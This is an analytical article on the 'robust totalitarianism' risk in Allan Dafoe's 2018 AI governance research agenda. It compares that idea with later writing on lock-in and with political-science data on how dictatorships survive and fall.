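# Robust totalitarianism in the 2018 Centre for the Governance of AI research agenda

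## What did the 2018 agenda say about robust totalitarianism?

Robust totalitarianism is totalitarian rule that artificial intelligence (AI) makes easier to establish and harder to end. In the research agenda *AI Governance*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe (2018) listed it first among four sources of catastrophic risk from advanced AI. He gave it two sentences in that list and did not define "robust". Nearly thirty pages later, he discussed the technologies mentioned in those sentences in a section on forms of government. The rest of the agenda contains only a few scattered remarks on the subject.

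### The document and its author

Dafoe finished a first draft of the agenda in July 2017 and published the 53-page version 1.0 on 27 August 2018. By then he was director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a group within the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford. The group was new, and in May 2018 he told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that the group had almost a dozen people and that he had a research agenda "in the works" (Wiblin and Harris 2018, *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*). His earlier research was on war and peace between states. His speaker biography for a talk at Stanford in January 2018 mentions the causes of the liberal peace and the role of reputation and honour in war, but not dictatorships (CISAC 2018, *Governing the AI Revolution*). He now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, according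 to GovAI's *Allan Dafoe*, a profile on the website of the centre he founded.

The intended readers were "scholars, policymakers, and philanthropists who prioritize addressing extreme stakes". Dafoe gave the example of the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. His preface contains six disclaimers, several of which affect how far the passages on totalitarianism can be relied on. He covered extreme risks partly because markets often fail to address them, not necessarily because he thought such outcomes were likely or mattered most. He also warned that some of his sentences represent a large body of thought. He called the document "not authoritative" because he discussed topics beyond his expertise and treated some in less detail than they deserve, and he invited experts to write short reviews to fill the gaps.

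He also declined to tell researchers which problems to work on first, so his listing robust totalitarianism first is weak evidence that he thought it the worst or most likely of the four risks. He did hint at an order in the overview, where he introduced international security with the words "potentially most importantly".

### Authoritarian and totalitarian rule

An authoritarian regime is a government that people cannot remove through free and fair elections. A totalitarian regime is an authoritarian regime that also tries to control private life, belief and all independent organisation.

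Political scientists have long distinguished totalitarian from authoritarian rule. In *Totalitarian Dictatorship and Autocracy* (1956), Carl Friedrich and Zbigniew Brzezinski described totalitarian rule by six features: an official ideology covering all of life, a single mass party usually led by one man, a secret police that rules by terror, and monopolies over mass communication, weapons and the economy. They argued that the monopolies over communication and weapons depended on modern technology, which earlier tyrants had lacked. In the 1960s, Juan Linz used the example of Franco's Spain to argue that many regimes were neither totalitarian nor democratic. In these regimes, which he called authoritarian, bodies such as the church and the army keep some independence, and the rulers have a general outlook rather than a worked-out ideology and mostly want the population to stay out of politics.

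Dafoe did not make this distinction and used both words. In his abstract, he warned of "reinforced totalitarianism". Seven months earlier, the CISAC notice had used nearly the same sentence, but with "reinforced authoritarianism". *Governing the AI Revolution*, an undated set of slides from Dafoe's time at Yale, groups mass surveillance, profiling, tailored persuasion and lethal autonomous weapons under "Surveillance and Control". It lists "Authoritarian Control" as a research topic and does not mention totalitarianism.

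The phrase "robust totalitarianism" appears once in the agenda, in the risk list. "Totalitarian" or "totalitarianism" also appears in the abstract, the overview, the opening of the part on politics and the later pages on global institutions. Dafoe explained how the technologies would affect a government only in section 4.1, where he wrote of "authoritarian systems" and "a dictator". He seems to have meant much the same thing by "authoritarian" and "totalitarian", since he referred the reader back to section 4.1 when he asked, in section 6.4, how to build a government that resists sliding into totalitarianism.

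By the older definitions, the danger he described is closer to authoritarian rule with better tools than to totalitarianism. His technologies correspond to three of Friedrich and Brzezinski's six features of totalitarianism: the secret police, the control of communication and the control of weapons. When he wrote about totalitarianism, he did not discuss the other three, which are an official ideology, a mass party and command of the economy. A ruler who wanted only to keep the population quiet could use every tool he named. Evidence about ordinary dictatorships, which are far more numerous than totalitarian ones, therefore bears directly on his claims.

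### The four catastrophic risks

Dafoe led up to his list with a hypothetical case. A leading AI laboratory comes to believe that a big push lasting six to 24 months would give it superhuman capabilities in "strategic domains". Lie detection and the mapping and manipulation of social networks were among his examples. He then set out four sources of catastrophe:

1. Robust totalitarianism.
2. War between great powers, possibly nuclear. One state might attack to forestall a rival, or a crisis might escalate faster than people could manage.
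3. Superhuman AI systems whose aims do not fully match human values, leading to human extinction or some other permanent loss.
4. The erosion of values by competition, as each actor gives up what it cares about in order to keep pace with the others.

He treated all four as negative externalities, harms that fall on people other than those responsible for them. He thought the right institutions could radically reduce these risks and plausibly eliminate them.

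The entry on totalitarianism opens with technologies that could enable it: advanced lie detection, social manipulation, autonomous weapons, and "ubiquitous physical sensors and digital footprints". The list doesn't include the role of each technology, but the roles are easy to infer. Cameras and other sensors, along with the records people leave when they search, pay or carry a phone, would show what people do. Lie detection would provide information about what they think, and social manipulation would change it. Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each attack, would provide force against those who still resisted.

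Dafoe then wrote that power and control could "radically shift away from publics, towards elites and especially leaders", making democracies vulnerable to "totalitarian backsliding, capture, and consolidation". He gave no separate reason for expecting leaders to gain most, though a tool that strengthens a ruling group against the population need not strengthen the leader against the rest of the group. He also did not define backsliding, capture or consolidation. In ordinary usage, backsliding means that an elected government gradually weakens elections, courts and the press, capture means that a faction seizes the state, and consolidation is the stage at which new rulers make their position secure.

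Although its title suggests durability, the entry on robust totalitarianism is mostly about how a democracy might be lost. It does not mention countries that are already dictatorships. They come up in the agenda's overview, in a question about whether AI-enabled surveillance, persuasion and robotics would make totalitarian systems "more capable and resilient". That question is the closest the agenda comes to explaining "robust".

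### Section 4.1: forms of government

Section 4.1 takes up less than three pages. Dafoe started from the view that whether a government answers to voters and conducts its business in the open depends on many factors, some of which advanced AI will plausibly alter. He picked out six:

- the distribution of wealth and of control over economic assets
- surveillance technologies
- repression technologies
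- persuasion technologies
- personal advisor technologies
- collective action technologies, which help people to organise

Dafoe gave three reasons why the subject matters for extreme stakes. Trends in domestic government bear on long-term trends in the type of regime, such as the spread or decline of democracy. They could also change the character of the main actors in AI strategy, such as the Chinese and US governments, and they affect what kinds of global institution are feasible. In giving these reasons, Dafoe didn't explain why totalitarian rule would in itself be a catastrophe, presumably because he took that as given.

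The subsection on inequality (4.1.1) is two sentences long. It contains only the advice that somebody should review the large literature on inequality and government and apply its lessons, with no claim about AI.

Dafoe gave reasons to think that surveillance (4.1.2) could strengthen authoritarian systems. He thought it plausible that people's everyday use of digital systems would soon generate enough information to reveal their behaviour, intentions, psychology and social ties. His examples of sources include search queries, emails, face recognition and the tracking of devices by their MAC addresses, the identifiers that phones and laptops use on a network. A "first order effect" would seem to be a shift of power towards whoever could use this information, which would plausibly reinforce government authority, "and thus authoritarian systems". The last step is weak because better information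 would also strengthen the police of a democracy, and he did not show why authoritarian governments in particular should gain.

Dafoe also saw benefits in surveillance. It could help states check that others were keeping to agreements on AI, or help prevent the building of world-destroying technology, and cryptography might allow some surveillance without giving up privacy. In section 8, he wrote that safety from dangerous AI may require extensive surveillance of AI projects and even a "concentration of power and authority". In the same section, he called for institutions that resist "totalitarian capture" and listed safeguards that countries have used, such as fair elections, independent courts and federalism. Some remedies for the other risks would therefore create some of the conditions that robust totalitarianism depends on, a tension he noticed but did not resolve.

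The agenda covers repression and persuasion in a single paragraph (4.1.3). Dafoe wrote that profiling, the mapping of social networks, surveillance, lie detection, persuasion at scale and affordable autonomous weapons "could all radically shift power to states". A state that wanted to could use them to watch and disrupt groups working against it. Dafoe also wrote that autonomous weapons could let a dictator "repress without requiring the consent of military officers or personnel". He added that the need for this consent has historically been one check on leaders.

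Dafoe had made this point more fully in his interview with Wiblin and Harris. He said that many authoritarian governments fell because the army would not fire on citizens, and that weapons with a chain of command that bypasses people could remove "that protection of human decency". The agenda mentions the historical claim only in a subordinate clause, without examples or a reference.

The last subsection (4.1.4) covers tools that might strengthen citizens, including personal AI advisors and software for assembling new political coalitions. Dafoe expected that advisors good enough to help people take part in politics would arrive relatively late, because they might need something close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he took to mean AI that can reason broadly across domains. He did not predict a similar delay for tools of surveillance and repression. If he was right about both,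 rulers would get their tools before citizens got theirs, though he did not draw that conclusion himself.

### How far the claims go

Nearly every sentence quoted above is hedged with "could", "may" or "plausibly". Dafoe gave no probability for robust totalitarianism, although he did report survey estimates of about a 10% chance that AI would outperform people at all tasks within ten years and a 25% chance within twenty.

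He also noted that the questions about domestic politics are "generally less relevant to short timelines", such as AGI arriving within ten years. He did not explain why, but he may have seen totalitarianism mainly as a danger of the long approach to general AI, when more limited systems would have time to change how countries are run. Other passages fit that reading. The agenda counts the promotion of "oppressive totalitarianism" among the catastrophic risks that could come "short of human-level AI". In the Wiblin and Harris interview he went further, saying that universal surveillance and robotic repression could follow from the AI of 2018, given more data, sensors and computing power, even if research stopped. On this view, the argument that robust totalitarianism is a risk does not depend on forecasts of superintelligence, and people can test much of it against existing systems.

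The encyclopedia entry *Totalitarianism* on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, cites section 4.1 for the claim that AI could entrench existing totalitarian regimes and cause democracies to slide into totalitarianism, but the section contains only the more general point that surveillance would plausibly reinforce authoritarian systems. The slide into totalitarianism appears in the risk list, and the closest match for entrenchment is the overview's question about resilience. The entry does acknowledge that there is no detailed analysis of AI's effect on the risk of totalitarianism.

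In 2018, Dafoe expected AI to displace middle-class jobs, shrink labour's share of national income and increase inequality. The political effects he described were public demands for redistribution, aimed at the dominant AI companies, and public doubts about the legitimacy of different models of government. He did not make the argument, now common in discussions of AI and power, that automation would free rulers from depending on the people who work and pay taxes, nor did he suggest that rulers could ignore people who lost their jobs.

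Dafoe (2022) came closer four years later in *AI Governance*, a chapter of *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*. He wrote that labour's declining share could erode the relative equality on which democracy rests. Workers and liberal institutions had arguably done well over the past two centuries because new technology depended on them, economically and militarily, and he warned that this might not continue.

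The agenda also doesn't include the claim that AI would make a dictatorship permanent. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, came close to that claim in a passage quoted in Truex's *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*. He warned of repression that would be "extremely difficult to reform or overthrow", because machines would not share the limits on how inhumane people are willing to be. The mechanism is the same as in section 4.1.3, but the word "permanent" in the agenda refers to the third risk, the loss of value from misaligned AI. In the 2022 chapter, Dafoe likewise reserved "lock-in" for the values that might survive unchecked competition. His only claim there about totalitarianism was that surveillance, manipulation, lie detection and autonomous weapons could make it "more robust", which treats robustness as a matter of degree.

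## What would make a totalitarian regime robust?

Dafoe never defined "robust", and the word could mean at least four things when applied to a totalitarian regime:

- Longer life: the regime lasts longer, on average, than earlier ones did.
- Resistance to shocks: it survives particular threats, such as protest, a coup, the ruler's death, war or economic failure.
- Spread: more countries come under totalitarian rule.
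- Near-permanence: ending the regime becomes almost impossible for a very long time, a condition that writers on AI call lock-in.

Totalitarianism may become more robust in one sense but not in another. Better surveillance might help a ruler stop protests but do nothing to settle who takes over when he dies. If AI caused more democracies to collapse, totalitarian rule would spread even if the new regimes lasted no longer than the old ones.

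### Clues in the agenda

Dafoe's phrase "reinforced totalitarianism" suggests an existing regime that grows stronger, whereas "consolidation" applies to a new one. He also asks about "more capable and resilient" totalitarian systems. How much a regime can do to its population is separate from how hard it is to remove. The Khmer Rouge, for example, murdered about a quarter of Cambodia's people but ruled for only four years, as 80,000 Hours noted in a profile of what it calls stable totalitarianism.

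Dafoe also wrote that the kind of government he would welcome should be "robust against sliding into totalitarianism", with institutions "resilient to drift and hijacking". Drift presumably means slow change from within, and hijacking means seizure by a faction. By the same standard, a dictatorship would be robust if it neither softened over time nor lost power to its opponents. This is probably the best reading of "robust totalitarianism". It is closest to resistance to shocks and sets no minimum duration.

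He mentioned a worldwide version once, when he listed "global tyranny" among the dangers he thought might come from superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at all important tasks. He did not connect global tyranny with robust totalitarianism.

Between January and August 2018, Dafoe revised the list that had appeared in CISAC's notice. He changed "authoritarianism" to "totalitarianism" but softened two other items, dropping "massive" from "massive labor displacement" and "extreme" from "extreme inequality". He never explained why he made the first item stronger. He may have chosen the new word to suit his readers, since "totalitarianism" was already the usual term in writing about existential risk.

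### Earlier writing on lasting totalitarian rule

That literature began with *Existential Risks* (2002), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that would either destroy intelligent life that originated on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bloom, Pace and colleagues quote this definition in *Existential risk*, an encyclopedia entry on the Alignment Forum, and give permanent global totalitarianism as an example.

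Two of Bostrom's scenarios involve such a regime. Under the heading "Repressive totalitarian global regime", he imagined a stable, intolerant world government that allows only a small part of the good an advanced civilisation could achieve. He thought a small group might set it up by controlling the first superintelligence and choosing its goals. He did not explain what would keep it stable.

Bostrom gives the explanation in his other scenario, where a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement comes to dominate the world. Advanced surveillance or mind control might then make its government "stable against insurrections" and halt progress permanently. This is the closest Bostrom's paper comes to Dafoe's list of technologies. But the movement already rules the world before the technology matters, whereas Dafoe was worried about how a single democracy might be lost.

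The economist Bryan Caplan gave the subject its first extended treatment in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković. In the agenda, Dafoe cited Eliezer Yudkowsky's chapter on AI from that book but not Caplan's.

Caplan (2008), in *The totalitarian threat*, wrote that totalitarian governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, and that they needed only a small fraction of this brutality to stay in power and used the rest mainly to turn ordinary people into willing servants of their rulers. A ruling party can therefore give up totalitarian aims without giving up power, and Caplan's own cases support this. In a draft he quoted on the blog Econlib (2005), he noted that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its people after Stalin died, decades before the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping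 let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives, and the party that Mao led still governs China. Of Caplan's three main examples, only Nazi Germany was still fully totalitarian when it fell, and it took a world war to bring it down.

Caplan asked whether the short lives of past totalitarian regimes were "inherent or accidental". If totalitarian rule always ends quickly, it hardly counts as a global catastrophic risk. But if those regimes ended early by chance, later rulers could learn from them and last much longer.

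Caplan's own explanation centred on succession. The founders of these regimes believed in their doctrine, but their successors often did not, partly because they could see that other societies were richer and freer. A regime could try to protect its future leaders from such doubts by cutting them off from the outside world, but it would then fall behind its rivals in science, industry and weapons. Caplan concluded that the great technological danger was "anything that helps solve the problem of succession", and the great political danger was movement towards world government, which would leave no outside world to learn from.

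In a discussion on Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary Part 6*, one contributor suggested that successors may also be milder because dictators get rid of anyone as ruthless as themselves. North Korea might be an exception because its rulers could choose and train a successor within the family. Another contributor, Alcorn, doubted that family succession selects for effective brutality. Both ideas are plausible, but with so few totalitarian successions to study, it is hard to distinguish their effects from chance.

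Dafoe's list of technologies includes none aimed at succession, so the agenda leaves out the threat that mattered most on Caplan's account. Lie detection might help a ruler find a loyal heir, but it could not guarantee that the heir would still believe in the regime twenty years later.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* was a more immediate source. Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and 24 colleagues, including Dafoe, published the report in February 2018. In the part on political security, they argued that AI could automate surveillance, targeted propaganda and the faking of video, and that the resulting threats were most serious in authoritarian states. They considered only technology that existed or was plausible within about five years, and made no claim about how long regimes would last. Dafoe cited the report in his section on near-term international security but not in section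 4.1, where he discussed the same tools.

By the summer of 2018, one group of writers had described tools of repression that might arrive within years, and another had imagined regimes that might last forever. Dafoe's entry on robust totalitarianism includes the technologies the first group described, but it appears in a list of catastrophes influenced more by the second.

### The arithmetic of regime survival

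Numbers make it easier to see how much the four meanings differ. A regime's hazard rate is the chance that it ends during a given year if it has survived to the start of that year. If the hazard rate is *h* every year, the chance of surviving *t* years is (1 − *h*)^*t*, and the average life is 1/*h* years. The rates below are illustrations and do not come from data on real regimes.

| Yearly hazard | Average life | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
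|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 years | 0.6% | practically zero |
| 1% | 100 years | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 90% | 37% |
| 0.07% | about 1,430 years | 93% | 50% |

If the hazard fell from 5% to 1%, the regime would last five times as long on average, and its chance of surviving a century would rise about sixtyfold. That would be a disaster for the people living under it, but the regime would still have almost no chance of lasting a millennium. For an even chance of that, the hazard would have to fall to about 0.07%. Evidence that AI makes dictatorships last somewhat longer is therefore very weak evidence that it could make one last for ever.

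The same calculation works for separate shocks. Suppose that protest, coups, succession, war and economic failure each have a 1% chance of ending a regime in any year, independently of one another. The combined hazard is about 4.9% a year, and the regime lasts 20 years on average. If AI eliminated the risk from protest and coups, the hazard would fall to about 3% and the average life would rise to 34 years. The regime would still have only about a 5% chance of surviving a century, because succession, war and economic failure could still end it.

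Estimates of how long totalitarianism will last should also include the chance that a regime softens while staying in power. If a regime has a 2% chance each year of falling and a separate 2% chance each year of giving up its totalitarian aims, the government will last 50 years on average, but totalitarian rule will last only about 25. A study that counts only the fall of governments would record China since 1949 as one uninterrupted regime and miss the change after Mao.

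In the long run, the number of totalitarian regimes equals the number that start each year multiplied by their average life. If one starts every year and each lasts 20 years, there will be about 20 at any time. If two start every year instead, there will be about 40, even though none is harder to bring down. 80,000 Hours reports that V-Dem, a research institute that studies democracy, classifies about half the world's countries as autocratic. That figure alone doesn't show whether autocracies have become more durable or just more common.

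These calculations unrealistically assume that every regime has the same constant hazard. Suppose that nine in ten new regimes have a hazard of 5%, but the tenth has technology that cuts its hazard to 0.01%. The average hazard among new regimes would still be about 4.5%, but about 9% of them would last a thousand years, nearly all of them regimes with the technology. People who fear near-permanent totalitarianism have something like this in mind. Past dictatorships can't settle whether they are right, because none had the technology, so their case has to rest on an argument about how it would work.

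A regime with any constant hazard above zero will almost certainly end at some point. A regime can have a real chance of lasting for ever only if its hazard keeps shrinking fast enough. If the hazard started at 1% a year and shrank by a hundredth of its size every year, for example, the regime would have about a 37% chance of never ending. A ruler would need to become steadily more secure, century after century, and any claim that AI could make a dictatorship permanent needs an explanation of why that would happen.

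### Definitions since 2018

Later writers mostly chose near-permanence, and they set the bar at very different heights.

Toby Ord, a philosopher who was then Dafoe's colleague at the Future of Humanity Institute, included "unrecoverable dystopia" among the forms of existential catastrophe in *The Precipice* (2020). He divided such dystopias by who wants them: nobody, a small group that enforces its wishes on everyone else, or most of the population. Totalitarian rule falls into the second category. Ord counted it as an existential catastrophe because humanity could not recover from it. A regime that ruled the whole world for two centuries and then collapsed would not normally meet his definition, however terrible it was.

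The 80,000 Hours profile is less consistent. It first defines stable totalitarianism as a regime lasting "many millennia, or even in perpetuity", but later allows "centuries or millennia". To have an even chance of lasting 200 years, a regime needs a yearly risk of ending of about 0.35%. For 5,000 years, the risk must be about 0.014%, which is 25 times lower. None of the profile's three historical cases has reached 200 years. Nazi Germany lasted 12 years, and the Soviet Union lasted 74 (1917 to 1991), though the profile says 79. North Korea's Kim dynasty had lasted 76 years when 80,000 Hours wrote the profile.

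80,000 Hours broke the danger into three steps. A totalitarian regime has to emerge, come to dominate a large part of the world, and then entrench itself against foreign competition, domestic resistance and gradual change. It put the chance of all three happening over roughly the next century at below 1%, using what it called a highly simplified calculation. The calculation assumed that a dictator who tried to entrench his regime would have a 5% chance of succeeding, if entrenchment were possible. 80,000 Hours said it was "pretty uncertain" about all the numbers.

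Caplan had estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge in the next thousand years and then last at least another thousand, and he repeated the estimate on Econlib (2008). It covers ten times as long as the 80,000 Hours estimate, and spread evenly over ten centuries it comes to about 0.5% a century. The two estimates also cover different events, since 80,000 Hours included a regime that entrenches itself in a single great power. Neither comes from a tested model, so their rough agreement shows only that the guesses are similar.

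*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the most ambitious claims. They argued that artificial general intelligence would make it possible to preserve a detailed set of goals without error, and to build institutions that would competently pursue those goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. To have an even chance of lasting one million years, an institution would need a yearly risk of failure of about 0.00007%. They argued that such institutions would be feasible, not that they were likely, and assumed that the institution would start with the backing of most of the world's economic and military power.

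If they are right, AI could solve Caplan's problem of succession, because a ruler would no longer need an heir who shared his beliefs. As 80,000 Hours described it, he could direct an AI system to keep pursuing his goals after his death and give it control of the army, surveillance and cyber security. Digital error correction, which stores information with enough redundancy to repair damaged copies, would prevent the goals from changing. The system also would not grow old, lose faith or envy life abroad.

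This would remove a weakness of past regimes, but several other things would have to go right for the ruler. Error correction preserves whatever goals the system starts with, including mistakes. The ruler would have to specify what he wanted well enough to cover situations centuries after his death, and build a system that actually pursued it. This is the problem of misaligned AI, the third catastrophe in Dafoe's list, and it would hinder a dictator for as long as it remained unsolved. He would also have to hand over control of his forces to the system while he was alive, or trust his officials to do so after his death, and many of them would have good reasons to disobey.

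The profile describes such a regime as "truly stable" but rates its chance of success as low, for related reasons. A ruler who wanted to govern forever would face technical obstacles and fierce resistance, and would have to anticipate social and technological changes that nobody can yet foresee.

Dafoe's phrase is looser than these definitions, but the two are easily confused. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry uses his term for what 80,000 Hours calls stable totalitarianism, and an earlier 80,000 Hours profile, *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, lists the agenda as further reading. A reader who comes to Dafoe from either page could wrongly suppose that he was predicting a regime that would last for millennia.

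### Can a regime be robust while it has foreign rivals?

Caplan thought a totalitarian state was very unlikely to be robust while free societies exist. It has to compete with them, which means letting its future leaders learn from them. Rivals can also defeat it in war. The Allies destroyed the Nazi regime, and Vietnam invaded Cambodia and drove out the Khmer Rouge.

His estimate depended heavily on the number of countries. In the 2008 chapter, he lowered it from 5% to 0.1% on the assumption that the number of independent countries would not fall over the next thousand years, and raised it to 25% on the assumption that the number would fall to one. Some of that gap arises because he was estimating the risk of a totalitarian world government, which can hardly exist alongside as many independent countries as there are today. His numbers are therefore little help in judging whether a totalitarian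 regime could last in one country among many.

This was also why he distrusted world government as a remedy for other catastrophes. He argued that people who turned to it for protection could help bring about something worse. 80,000 Hours shared the worry but thought that institutions with strong enforcement powers might still be necessary, and admitted that it did not know how to balance the two dangers.

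North Korea suggests that a totalitarian regime can survive even when it falls far behind a rival. It has existed since 1948 next to South Korea, which shares its language, is richer, and has been a democracy since the late 1980s. The Kim family has passed on power twice, and Chinese support and later nuclear weapons have helped the regime survive. Rivals can even be useful to a ruler. Herb Kahler, a reader who commented on Caplan's 2005 post, pointed out that despots need an external enemy to justify extraordinary powers, and that a world government would not have one.

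80,000 Hours also thought that a totalitarian regime could shape the long-term future without ruling the world. It suggested that the most likely route may be to take over a single great power and keep control of it, because authoritarian government is already common.

Both answers can be right, because they concern different kinds of robustness. North Korea shows that a regime can outlive its founder, economic failure and a hostile neighbour without advanced AI. But its survival is not evidence of near-permanence, because a regime with a 1% chance of collapse each year would have about a 46% chance of lasting the 78 years from 1948 to 2026. Complete control at home would also not be enough for a regime to last millennia. If AI removed every domestic threat and left only a 0.5% yearly chance of defeat from abroad, the regime would last 200 years on average, but its chance of lasting a thousand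 years would be under 1%. A ruler who wanted near-permanence would also have to make foreign defeat extremely unlikely, by conquest, by deterrence or by joining a world government that he controlled.

AI could make it easier or harder for a closed country to keep up with foreign rivals. If AI systems at home could supply its science and engineering, it could keep up without sending its future leaders abroad, and Caplan's dilemma would largely disappear. If the best AI depended on foreign researchers, chips and open scientific exchange, isolation would hold a country back more than it did in the twentieth century. Dafoe asked in a footnote to his section on measuring AI progress whether China could become a decisive leader in AI without becoming more scientifically open. He was writing about competition between states and did not mention that the answer also affects how long a totalitarian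 government could last.

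## What evidence did the agenda have about how dictatorships end?

In the sections on forms of government and inequality (4.1 and 4.2), Dafoe cited no research on how dictatorships survive or fall. Of the seven footnotes in these sections (87 to 93), one concerns cryptography, one is an acknowledgement, four concern labour economics, and the last describes three studies of automation and political opinion in democracies. By 2018, political scientists had spent decades collecting data on how authoritarian rule ends. Their findings suggest that Dafoe paid too much attention to the threat rulers face from the population and too little to the threat from their own allies.

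### The seven footnotes

In note 87, Dafoe listed two blog posts, a talk and a review, mostly about ways to analyse encrypted data without reading it, to support his hope that surveillance could respect privacy. In note 88, he thanked Carl Shulman for ideas about AI translation, political filters and sincerity detection. Notes 89 to 92 belong to section 4.2 and cover a paper by Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz on AI and the distribution of income, several forecasts of how many jobs machines could take, and research on labour's falling share of national income.

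The subsections on inequality (4.1.1) and on repression and persuasion (4.1.3) have no footnotes. Dafoe therefore gave no source for his claim about the consent of officers, and he named no works from the inequality literature that he wanted researchers to review.

Other parts of the agenda have far more references. In his list of catastrophic risks, Dafoe cited books and papers by Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others for the entry on misaligned AI. He cited nothing for the entry on great-power war, but he recommended a syllabus and four other works in the later section on international security. For robust totalitarianism, he gave neither citations in the list nor recommended reading later on. His own field may explain some of this. The people he thanked for help with the agenda include the political scientists Kenneth Schultz, Duncan Snidal and Robert Trager, who all specialise in international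 relations.

### Three studies of automation and politics

Note 93 is the only one of the seven with evidence about political behaviour. Dafoe used it to support the modest claim that automation "may already be affecting politics".

In the first study, Stefan Thewissen and David Rueda (2017) used survey data from 17 European countries between 2002 and 2012 to compare people's occupations with their views on redistribution. They found that people whose jobs were easier to automate supported redistribution more.

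Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig (2018) studied voting in 15 European democracies. They estimated how much industrial robots had affected different voters and regions, and found more support for nationalist and radical-right parties among those more affected. To separate the effect of robots from other local changes, they used the pace of robot adoption in other countries to predict adoption in each country.

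In the third study, Carl Benedikt Frey, Chinchih Chen and Thor Berger (2018) found that Donald Trump received more support in the 2016 US presidential election in areas where industry had adopted more robots. They calculated that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and therefore the presidency, if exposure to robots had not risen in the years before the election. This result is less certain than the correlation, because it assumes that robots caused all of the estimated difference in votes.

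None of the three studies is evidence about how dictatorships survive, because they measured opinions or votes in countries where people could state their views safely and remove a government at an election. In a dictatorship, people may hide their views, and a ruler who controls the count can ignore their votes. The technology also differs, since industrial robots replace workers but do not monitor, persuade or shoot people. At most, the studies are relevant to the other half of Dafoe's first risk, the loss of a democracy. Voters harmed by automation might elect a leader who then weakens the courts and the press, but Dafoe did not make that argument and none of the studies tested it.

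### Threats from allies and from the population

The most relevant book available in 2018 was probably *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) by the political scientist Milan Svolik. He argued that every dictator faces the two problems of controlling the population and of sharing power with the generals, ministers and party leaders who helped him into office and could remove him.

Svolik collected data on dictators who held office between 1946 and 2008. About two-thirds of them lost power in ways that broke the rules of their own regimes. He could identify the cause in 303 cases:

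- insiders removed 205 rulers in coups (68%)
- popular uprisings removed 32 (11%)
- 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise (10%)
- assassins killed 20 (7%)
- foreign powers removed 16 (5%)

The remaining third of dictators died naturally or left by a recognised procedure, such as an election, a vote of a ruling body or hereditary succession.

Dafoe mostly discusses the population. He mentions officers only as people who might refuse to carry out repression, although they can also seize power themselves. By Svolik's figures, a typical dictator had more to fear from regime insiders than from a popular uprising.

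Svolik also offered an explanation, missing from the agenda, of how some dictators escape their allies' control. In his model, a ruler and his allies begin with a rough division of power. The ruler is tempted to take more than his share, for example by putting his own men in charge of the police. His allies can threaten to overthrow him, but they may be killed if a coup fails, and they often can't tell whether he is exceeding his share. He can therefore get away with small power grabs. Each success makes him stronger and his allies' next threat weaker, until they can no longer remove him. Regular meetings of a party committee or ruling council slow this process by making it easier for the allies to see what he is doing.

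The model suggests why AI might benefit leaders in particular, which Dafoe asserted without giving a reason. If the ruler alone controls the surveillance system, he can see his allies plotting, but they can't see him breaking the bargain. If a party committee controls it, the committee could use it to detect the ruler's moves and restrain him. Who gains would therefore depend on who controls the system, and the agenda does not discuss who that would be.

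### When a ruler falls but the regime survives

A coup may replace one general with another and change little for the population. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, therefore counted regimes separately from rulers. They defined a regime by the formal and informal rules that determine which group can supply leaders and who influences policy. When Islamic extremists assassinated Anwar Sadat of Egypt in 1981, his successor, Hosni Mubarak, came from the same inner circle, so the regime continued. In Iran in 1979, clerics replaced the shah and his court, so one regime ended and another began without a period of democracy in between.

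They identified 280 authoritarian regimes between 1946 and 2010, in countries with more than a million people. Only about 45% of leadership changes ended the regime, and more than half of the regimes that ended gave way to another dictatorship. Fewer than a quarter of leadership changes led to democracy. Rulers lasted about seven years on average before someone forced them out. Regimes lasted about 14 years on average, which corresponds to about a 7% chance of ending each year.

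Estimates of how long autocracies last depend on what counts as the end of a regime. According to Geddes and colleagues, researchers who count every change of leader underestimate the durability of autocracies by about 50%, while those who count only transitions to democracy overestimate it by 100%. Anyone studying whether AI makes dictatorships more robust therefore has to choose a measure first, and could find an effect on one but not on the others.

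The rates also vary widely by type of regime. Military regimes, in which a group of officers rules and can restrain its leader, ended at a rate of about 13% a year, and monarchies at only about 2%. If those rates stayed constant, a military regime would last less than eight years on average and a monarchy about 50. This difference existed without AI, and it makes technology's effect on how long regimes last harder to measure. If regimes with extensive AI surveillance prove to last longer than others, but most of them are also monarchies or have strong ruling parties, their longer lives may have nothing to do with AI.

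Personalist regimes, where one man controls policy and appointments, are especially relevant to Dafoe's prediction that leaders would gain most. In these regimes the ruler and the regime fell at similar rates, because little of the regime existed apart from him. Geddes and colleagues found that such regimes had become steadily more common since 1946. If AI lets leaders do without parties and officer corps, more dictatorships could become personalist. The ruler might be safer while he lived, but his regime could lose the institutions that help other dictatorships outlast their leaders.

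Geddes and colleagues also found that 69% of personalist rulers suffered exile, prison or death after they lost power, compared with 37% of leaders of dominant-party regimes. A personalist ruler had a 36% chance of avoiding all three if democracy followed, and a 16% chance if another dictatorship did. Rulers with so much to lose have a strong reason to acquire any tool of repression that might keep them in office.

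### Why some dictatorships last for decades

Dafoe had access to two well-known explanations for why a few regimes survive crises that destroy others, which statistics on hundreds of regimes do not show. Neither explanation depends on advanced technology.

In *Authoritarian Resilience* (2003), Andrew Nathan tried to explain why the Chinese Communist Party was still in power when many observers had expected it to fall after the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. He argued that the party had made its rule more orderly by developing norms for choosing new leaders, promoting officials more on merit and less through factions, giving state bodies more specialised roles, and creating limited ways for citizens to take part in politics and complain. His main example was the handover from Jiang Zemin to Hu Jintao that began in 2002, which followed the party's own rules to an unusual degree.

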